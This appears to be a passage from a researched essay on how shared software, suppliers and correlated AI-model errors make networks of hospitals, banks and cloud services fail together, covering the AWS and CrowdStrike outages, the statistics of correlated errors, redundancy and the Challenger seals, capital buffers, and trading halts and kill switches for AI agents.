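Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the outage lasted until 2:20 p.m. Almost 12 of its 14½ hours came after the original fault was fixed. AWS's servers can start new virtual machines only if they have recently checked in with a management program, which relies on the DynamoDB database. When the database came back, so many servers needed to check in that their attempts expired before the program could finish them, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. AWS had no established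 procedure for this situation.

The next stage was a cascading metric failure inside one company. AWS uses automatic health checks to decide which machines should receive traffic, so a passed check is a proxy metric for a working machine. New machines entered service before their network settings had arrived, and some checks failed on healthy equipment. The software removed that equipment, returned it when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. This extra work slowed the health checks, so the software took even more working capacity out of service. Engineers ended the problem at 9:36 a.m. by turning off part of the automatic response.

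The outage also exposed links that few customers could have known about. Some users of Redshift, an AWS data service, couldn't log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because the software in every region looked up user groups in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but locked out legitimate customers, because its designers had prepared for the account system to stop responding but not to return incorrect data. An institution that reads other institutions' metrics has the same weakness if its software switches to a fallback only when a number is missing.

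Hopkins, who thinks normal accident theory explains hardly any real accidents, could reply that this was an ordinary software bug. Programmers have long known the risk of checking something once and acting on it later, and AWS could fix the fault as soon as it understood it. But the later stages had different causes, which fixing the first bug would not have removed. The damage was limited, since virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout.

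### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it frequently sends customers small files that describe new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never checked it. Several files sent to customers worked for the same reason. On 19 July 2024 the company released the first file that required a particular value in that field. The software tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

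CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the affected software to be back online.

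The CrowdStrike outage was closer to a component failure accident than a system accident, although the company's description of a "confluence" of problems suggests the latter. The mismatch, the missing test and the missing safeguard all concerned the same field, and a single check on the number of fields would have caught the error. The consequences after the release were also simple, because each computer that loaded the file crashed regardless of what the other computers did.

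The CrowdStrike file did so much damage because it went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files like this one skipped these stages, and customers could not delay them. Many customers probably thought they had more of a buffer than they did.

### Why shared errors don't average out

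Shared errors are more dangerous than separate ones even if they are no more frequent. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance each day of publishing a badly wrong bed count. If the errors are independent, ten or more hospitals are wrong together on fewer than one day in ten million. If a single program causes all the errors, every hospital is wrong on one day in a hundred. Both cases average one wrong count a day, but when the shared program fails, no neighboring hospital has a correct count to rely on.

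The effect on an average can be calculated. Let s be the typical size of one institution's error and r the correlation between any two institutions' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of n errors is ns² for the institutions separately plus n(n − 1)rs² for the pairs. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n).

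| Number of institutions | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32s | 0.38s | 0.57s | 0.74s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.24s | 0.51s | 0.71s |
| 1,000 | 0.03s | 0.23s | 0.50s | 0.71s |

With independent errors, going from 10 institutions to 1,000 makes the average ten times as accurate. At r = 0.25 it barely helps, because the error can never fall below s√r. In general, n correlated institutions provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so a hundred institutions with r = 0.25 provide about as much as four independent ones.

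In the earlier example, a planner added up the free beds at 25 hospitals, and each hospital's count was off by about two beds. The total is off by about 10 beds if the hospitals' errors are uncorrelated, but by about 26 if the errors have a correlation of 0.25.

Institutions can also become correlated by watching one another. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, describes experiments in which people who see each other's estimates move their own closer together, and the group may settle on a wrong answer. The same would happen to hospitals that adjust their forecasts after reading one another's.

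### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Institutions that buy AI models from different companies may still get the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent for random guesses. On a second set of questions, with 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

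Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people might often agree on them too. But when institutions all act on the same wrong answer, the reason they agree makes little difference to them.

Using a different supplier gives limited protection against shared errors. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by about 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 in the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Errors correlated at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models and at 0.42 among leading models from different companies.

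Kim et al. and Hossain et al. both found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged about 92 per cent of 400 pairs correctly, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open models judged 66 per cent correctly, with an error correlation of 0.20.

The better models fail together less often than the smaller ones, even though their errors are more strongly correlated, so correlation alone is a misleading guide to whether better AI will make networks safer. Two of the better judges, each wrong 8 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on about 4.8 per cent of pairs, more than seven times the 0.64 per cent expected from independent judges. Two of the smaller models, each wrong 34 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong on about 16 per cent. However, when one of the better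 models fails, another is more likely to fail with it than is the case among the smaller models.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But all three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

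Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the chance that every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 per cent of the problems, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Probably all the models fail a few problems for the same reason, which pairwise correlations don't capture. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would also count as failures by every model. Still, a regulator who measured only how often pairs of banks made the same error could underestimate the risk that all of them would.

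### Can models catch one another's errors?

A natural defense is to ask several models and compare their answers. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was often outvoted.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that averaging removes only some of the error in small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered independently around its own average, so averaging them removed the scatter. But the models' averages were wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Pooling 15 different models would have made this remaining error √15 (about 3.87) times smaller if it had been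 independent, but it did not shrink at all. Larger models may do better.

Chen also tested programs that try to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. In principle, this could have raised accuracy on a mixed set of questions from 92.3 to 96.7 per cent. Four increasingly sophisticated programs achieved almost none of that gain, because the wording of a question was little help in predicting which model would be right.

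Combining different types of model is more promising. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the group's information from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But the three leading models from different companies had reached 93.3 per cent by themselves. Adding weaker models makes a group more varied but not always more accurate, because they also make more mistakes.

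Models can grade each other's work instead of voting on answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The bias was larger for models from the judge's own company. If an insurer audits medical diagnosis codes with a model similar to the one the hospital used to write them, the audit may miss the errors that the hospital's software tends to make.

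### How many institutions share a supplier

Finance has the best recent data on shared suppliers. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 76 per cent of the financial firms they surveyed used models from OpenAI, 57 per cent used Google's and 35 per cent used Anthropic's. Many firms used more than one supplier. The chance that two of these firms picked at random both use OpenAI's models is about 58 per cent (0.76²). The three largest cloud companies served more than 80 per cent of the firms, and AWS alone served 46 per cent.

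Of the regulators surveyed, 48 per cent also used OpenAI's models, while about a quarter used no models of this kind. When a regulator uses AI to look for errors at a bank, its check is less independent if both rely on the same supplier.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly survey UK financial firms about their use of AI. In the latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), third parties supplied 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). A Chinese news report, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), says that three suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the earlier survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*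 (Bank of England, 2024), the top three had 73 per cent of reported cloud providers and 44 per cent of model providers. The two surveys may define the categories differently, so the increase for cloud services could be smaller or larger than six percentage points.

Only 24 per cent of the British firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Perrow treats limited understanding as one mark of complexity. But only 2 per cent of firms gave AI agents high autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to carry out trades in the next year. About 100 firms completed the survey, so these percentages are approximate.

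Banks that share an AI supplier don't necessarily share all its errors, because they may use different versions of a model for different tasks. Garvey and colleagues found that four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office. In Kohli's simulated share market, provider concentration mattered mainly when one provider's agents received false news. A fault at a cloud company is more likely to affect all its customers in the same way, as the AWS outage did.

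The suppliers may also share weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues point out that an attack that works on one model can work on others with a similar design, and that errors may build up as developers train new models on text written by earlier ones.

### From model tests to separate institutions

Most of these experiments put the same question to every model. Real institutions ask different questions about different patients and customers, which should make their errors less alike. But changing only a model's instructions may not make its errors differ enough. Hossain and colleagues found that, on their main set of questions, judges with the same style of instructions were no more correlated than judges with different styles.

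In a simulation closer to real institutions, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job description, then interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random ranking would have shut out only 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰). Some of the difference is legitimate, since a badly qualified applicant should do poorly everywhere, and the simulation can't show how many good applicants all 20 firms rejected by mistake. But it does show that firms with no links between them can turn down the same people.

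Similar errors also don't prove that errors travel from one institution to another. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* argues that errors passed between agents are hard to trace to their source, but it bases this on other research, not a new experiment. The beer game, in which small differences grew along the chain, is more direct evidence.

Unlike a network of institutions, a team of agents inside one company has a single owner, who can retrain the agents together or shut them all down, as AWS did when it turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. No one can do that to a region's hospitals and insurers. Separate institutions may also have more reason to check one another's figures, and they employ people who can refuse to follow the software. Spiro compared human forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT became available and found no clear shift towards the models'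 errors. However, the forecasters were unusually skilled, and the test had only about a one in four chance of detecting a small effect.

Experiments on teams of agents can help identify ways that errors spread, but their error rates can't be applied directly to hospitals or banks. A more realistic test would give agents separate owners, private data and conflicting goals, and let each reject the others' figures.

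### Simpler links and shared standards

Optimists can reply that complexity is a choice, and point to Perrow's observation that most systems become more linear over time. Standard interfaces are one way to make systems more linear. If 30 hospitals exchange bed counts and each uses its own format, there are 435 pairs of systems that could misread each other's data (30 × 29/2). With a common format, each hospital has to match only that one. CrowdStrike made this kind of repair after its 2024 crash. Its tools now check that a file's definition has the same number of fields as the software supplies, which removes the mismatch behind the crash.

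Simplicity can reduce efficiency, however. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow notes that Canada's nuclear reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. An institution under competitive pressure may prefer the more efficient design.

Simplification can also create a new common-mode failure. AWS used a single address plan for the whole region to make capacity easier to manage, so one deletion removed every address at DynamoDB's main entry point. Replacing 435 separate arrangements among 30 hospitals with one shared exchange would make all 30 depend on that exchange. The hospitals could avoid some of this risk by agreeing on a format while each keeps its own software.

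A standard works only if it defines what a number means as well as its format. In the bed-count example, the hospital's software counted predicted departures as free beds, and the dispatcher's software treated those beds as empty. Separate fields for beds empty now and beds expected to be empty by evening would prevent that mistake. But if all 30 hospitals used the same forecasting model to fill in the second field, their forecasts could still be wrong on the same evening.

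## Do buffers, backups and circuit breakers reduce the danger?

A hospital could have a second program check its bed forecasts before other institutions act on them. This helps only if the two programs make different mistakes and staff don't become careless because they rely on the check. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), an article on guards at nuclear plants, describes three ways that redundancy can backfire. The extra parts may share a cause of failure or damage one another, people may relax because they expect others to catch mistakes, and an organization that feels protected may take larger risks.

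### Extra engines and extra guards

Aircraft engines illustrate the first problem. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in ten, a rate far too high for a real engine but convenient for arithmetic. An aircraft with n engines crashes if any failure is of the destructive kind or if all the engines stop, which has a probability of

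1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ.

The risk is 10 per cent with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two, 11.5 per cent with three and 15.1 per cent with four, so the third engine adds more risk than it removes. Boeing used this type of analysis when it put two engines on the 777. AWS's 2025 outage happened because the extra copies of a program it ran for safety interfered with one another.

To illustrate shirking, Sagan supposes that one guard stops 75 per cent of attacks and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then stop 84 per cent of attacks, five only 56 per cent, and six none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that nobody has data on how strong the effect is. If each new guard instead makes the others 15 per cent less effective than they were, five guards stop about 92 per cent. Bunn also suggests that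 guards may run away if they feel hopelessly outnumbered, in which case a larger force would make each of them more effective. Mock attacks could supply the missing data. An insurer could similarly plant known errors in its files and compare how many a reviewer catches alone with how many they catch when a colleague also signs.

Sagan's example of the third problem is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Two rubber rings sealed the rocket joint that failed, and the second was a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, managers at the rocket's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold then stiffened both rings. Other explanations of the decision, including the gradual acceptance of damaged seals, are compatible with this one.

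Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates shared causes of failure, shirking and overconfidence. Shared causes made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking made this effect stronger. Overconfidence alone did not cause this decline, but it left the system with less margin when a shared cause occurred.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Most pairs of checkers don't damage each other the way engines can, but they may miss the same errors. Let q be the share of errors that each checker misses and β the fraction of those misses that come from a cause common to both. If the remaining misses are independent,

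share of errors that both miss = βq + [(1 − β)q]².

With q = 1 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Fraction of misses with a shared cause | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| One tenth | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| One half | 0.50% | 0.50% |

If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, both checkers miss the same defect 11 times as often as they would if they were independent. Adding a third checker then helps very little, because no number of checkers can reduce the joint miss rate below βq, the rate of shared misses. Halving the shared fraction to 5 per cent would lower the pair's joint miss rate to 0.06 per cent, which is lower than any number of the original checkers could achieve. Nuclear engineers have used this method for decades, and the NRC finds that shared causes often contribute substantially to the risk from a defect at a plant.

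For rare errors, β is close to the correlation between the two checkers' misses. Hossain and colleagues trained two AI judges from the same model, changing only the random starting point, and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between their errors. The average between different models was 0.24. If those correlations also held for checkers that each miss 1 per cent of errors, the two similar judges would both miss nearly 0.4 per cent of errors, and two different models about 0.25 per cent. Both rates are lower than a single checker's, but far above the 0.01 per cent expected if the misses were independent.

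*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides direct evidence from 30 pieces of code and text written by an AI model, each with five planted errors. One review by the same model, in a fresh session, found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by that model raised the total to 64, while a second review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. A weaker outside model was no better than the original model. Different models also raised false alarms, often claiming that a real feature or tool did not exist. The experiment is small, and an automatic matching rule that nobody checked by hand decided which errors counted as found.

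Redundancy can still help when failures are strongly linked. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, replacing the human programmers with AI agents from several companies. The agents wrote 48 versions of a missile-launch program from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, the single-version average would have been about 173.

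The versions tended to fail together where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Many drew the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Leveson and colleagues argue more generally that redundancy protects against random failures of parts but not against errors in the design. A second nurse will catch a slip in the first nurse's bed count, but if the hospital has told both to count beds as free when patients should leave them by evening, they will agree on a number that misleads the ambulance service. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) extends this to evidence, arguing that even very different AI reviewers can fail together when they read the same faulty record.

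Agreement among checkers is easy to overrate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test of nine AI judges from seven model families. When all nine agreed on a question, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

The program that combines the models' answers is another weak point. If it fails in 5 per cent of cases, the whole system fails in at least 5 per cent, however many models vote. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard warnings from the web pages of the European chemicals regulator. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs, while a majority vote of all three made one.

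### Who should act on a warning

Somebody also needs the authority to act when a checker finds an error. This brings back Perrow's dilemma, because a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs local discretion and central control at the same time. According to *Accidents, Normal*, most risky systems are too centralized, because designers and managers like to keep power at the center. Perrow saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

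Leveson and colleagues think local discretion works on an aircraft carrier partly because stopping is almost always safe there. A sailor who waves off a landing sends the aircraft back into a nearly empty sky. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been near misses like this. A nurse who turns ambulances away creates a similar risk, because the patients then go to another hospital that may be even fuller. To decide well, the nurse needs to know how full hospitals are across the region.

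AI monitoring could supply that knowledge. It could show the nurse in each ward the free beds and incoming ambulances across the region. It could also give managers at the center some of the nurses' detail, by searching thousands of ward reports for patterns the managers would never have time to find. *Agents of change*, a speech by Sarah Breeden (2026) as deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggests something similar for finance, a "digital twin" in which central banks could simulate how institutions affect one another.

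Pessimists answer that a monitor relies on the region's metrics, including the faulty ones. Leveson and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified. A central program that redirects every ambulance in a region could make the same kind of mistake, with no other dispatcher working from different information.

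AI eases the part of the dilemma that comes from missing information. It helps little with combinations of failures that don't show up in the data, so someone on the ward still needs the right to overrule the program in those cases. A region could test this arrangement by recording each case where staff judgment differs from the software's output and checking later which was correct.

### Capital buffers in 2020

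Banks hold buffers that regulators want them to use up in a crisis. A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. International rules require banks to hold capital of the highest quality equal to at least 4.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank may use the buffer, but then has to limit dividends and bonuses until the buffer is rebuilt.

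Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $7 billion of capital, and it loses $1 billion. If it uses its buffer, its capital ratio drops from 7 per cent to about 6 per cent and it can go on lending. If it wants to return to 7 per cent without raising new capital, it has to shrink its risk-weighted assets to about $86 billion. A bank that won't use its buffer can therefore cause a shortage of credit for its customers.

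Few banks drew on these buffers in 2020. Governments supported borrowers, many regulators stopped or limited dividends, and capital ratios generally rose. Banks had also entered the pandemic with much more capital than in 2008. According to investingLive (2026), Breeden credits the reforms made after that crisis with much of the system's resilience since then, but warns that risk has moved to less regulated areas.

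The pandemic was a weak test of how much loss the buffers could absorb, but it showed how banks treat them. The Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, found signs that banks with little capital above their buffers lent less than banks with more. The banks that lent less seem to have treated the top of the buffer as the minimum. Charles Goodhart has compared such a minimum to a rule that one taxi must always wait at the station, which means the last taxi can't take a passenger who arrives late at night.

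Regulators can avoid part of this problem by lowering the requirement when a crisis begins. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut a separate buffer from 1 per cent to zero, so banks could use the released capital without falling below any requirement. A hospital regulator that required a few free beds would likewise have to say who may fill them and when. Otherwise a manager might keep a bed empty to satisfy the rule while a patient waits in an ambulance.

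### When the buffer becomes a target

Once a regulator requires a buffer, the buffer's reported size becomes a proxy metric for safety, and banks can raise the reported figure without becoming safer. The capital ratio divides capital by risk-weighted assets, so a bank can raise it by choosing assets with low risk weights. With $8 million of capital and an 8 per cent target, a bank can hold $100 million of ordinary company loans, which have a weight of 100 per cent. If it instead chooses assets with a weight of 20 per cent, as highly rated mortgage securities often had before 2008, it can hold $500 million of them and report the same ratio. A 2 per cent loss would cost the bank $2 million on the company loans but $10 million on the low-weight assets, which is more than its capital.

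Many large banks also use their own models to calculate some risk weights. Economists who compared German banks' models with later loan outcomes found that the models had predicted too few defaults. These errors reduced the capital the banks had to hold, much as hospitals' coding errors tend to increase what the hospitals are paid.

Regulators responded with a second measure, the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. The bank with $500 million of assets has a leverage ratio of 1.6 per cent, below the international minimum of 3 per cent. But because the leverage ratio treats safe and risky assets alike, it gives banks a reason to prefer risky ones. Regulators have good reason to use both measures, since gaming both at once is harder than gaming either alone. Requirements for slack in hospitals would also need a second measure, so a regulator that counted free beds should also count the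 nurses available to staff them.

### Trading halts and the rush to sell

US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The first limit stopped the market on four days in March 2020. The halts did not end the selling, as the index closed down 7.6, 9.5 and 12.0 per cent on the first three days and 5.2 per cent on the fourth. The market never reached the second limit, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. The exchanges, which were judging their own rule, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

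A halt could also cause the rush it is supposed to prevent. Traders who have to sell today may hurry if they think the market is about to close, and their sales push prices towards the limit. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. The market hit both limits that day. Three days later it hit the first within a quarter of an hour of opening and the second within minutes of reopening, and regulators then suspended the rule. The limits were only 2 percentage points apart, so sellers had a strong reason to hurry. But investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

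Evidence from calmer conditions is mixed. Taiwan's stock exchange has long limited how far a share's price can move in a day. Economists found clear evidence that prices there tended to speed up as they approached the upper limit, but only weak evidence that they did so near the lower one. A short pause with the next limit far away, like the five-second stop in 2010, gives traders less reason to rush than a rule that may close the market for the day.

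### Kill switches for AI agents

Breeden raised the idea of similar limits for AI in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026. She worries that agents may react alike to the same trigger and amplify a fall in prices. One possible safeguard is a circuit breaker or kill switch that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presents this as a question for research and notes that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work. The Bank of England is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

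Seers (2026) describes the speech as a change of position after years of the Bank insisting that its existing rules were enough. Breeden now considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every action an agent takes.

A kill switch for agents is harder to design than a trading halt. A fall in an index is easy to measure, but an exchange can't easily tell which orders came from a faulty model. If agents are many of the buyers as well as the sellers, switching them all off could leave too few buyers. Agents can also estimate the chance of a halt more precisely than people and act on it sooner, which could speed up the rush to sell before trading stops. A gradual limit on each agent's trading would give agents less reason to hurry than a single point at which all trading stops.

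Breeden's ideas for cyberattacks may be more useful outside finance. She asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, whether they should be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine arranged in 2022. A backup that shares no software with the main system lowers β directly, but a second copy of the main system does not.

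### Four remedies and their costs

Each of the main remedies attacks a different part of the pessimists' argument.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add slack | Competition removes slack | Idle beds, stock, staff or capital |
| Loosen links | One institution's output is another's input; automation removes delay | Slower service and lost efficiency |
| Vary models and timing | New checks do not keep up | Weaker models, more false alarms, more suppliers to manage |
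| Keep alternatives that don't use AI | One institution's output is another's input; new checks do not keep up | Staff who must practice work they rarely do |

Added slack is the most general remedy because it absorbs busy days and late deliveries as well as wrong numbers, though it only delays the damage from an error that nobody corrects. Competitors also have more reason to cut slack than any other remedy, so it probably needs a rule that applies to all of them, and they can game that rule.

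Loosening a link protects even against failures that nobody has imagined, provided they have to spread through that link. Air traffic controllers do this when they keep aircraft far apart. But a looser link also delays messages on ordinary days, when most of them are correct, and some patients wait longer because a dispatcher is phoning the ward.

Using different models makes a second check more independent, but the programmers' experience with ambiguous specifications suggests that institutions should also vary the instructions and data. Timing may matter more than the choice of supplier. In the simulated share market, varying the agents' risk settings helped far more than adding AI providers.

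Backups that don't use AI protect against a fault that affects every model at once. They decay without practice, and Robodebt showed how long an agency can take to bring back experienced staff. Suppose a hospital with 20 wards asks a nurse on each to count the empty beds twice a day, and each count takes three minutes. That takes two hours of nursing time a day, which is far less expensive than keeping five beds free. The counts would expose a forecast that had drifted for weeks, but they wouldn't help on an evening when the figures are right and the hospital is full.
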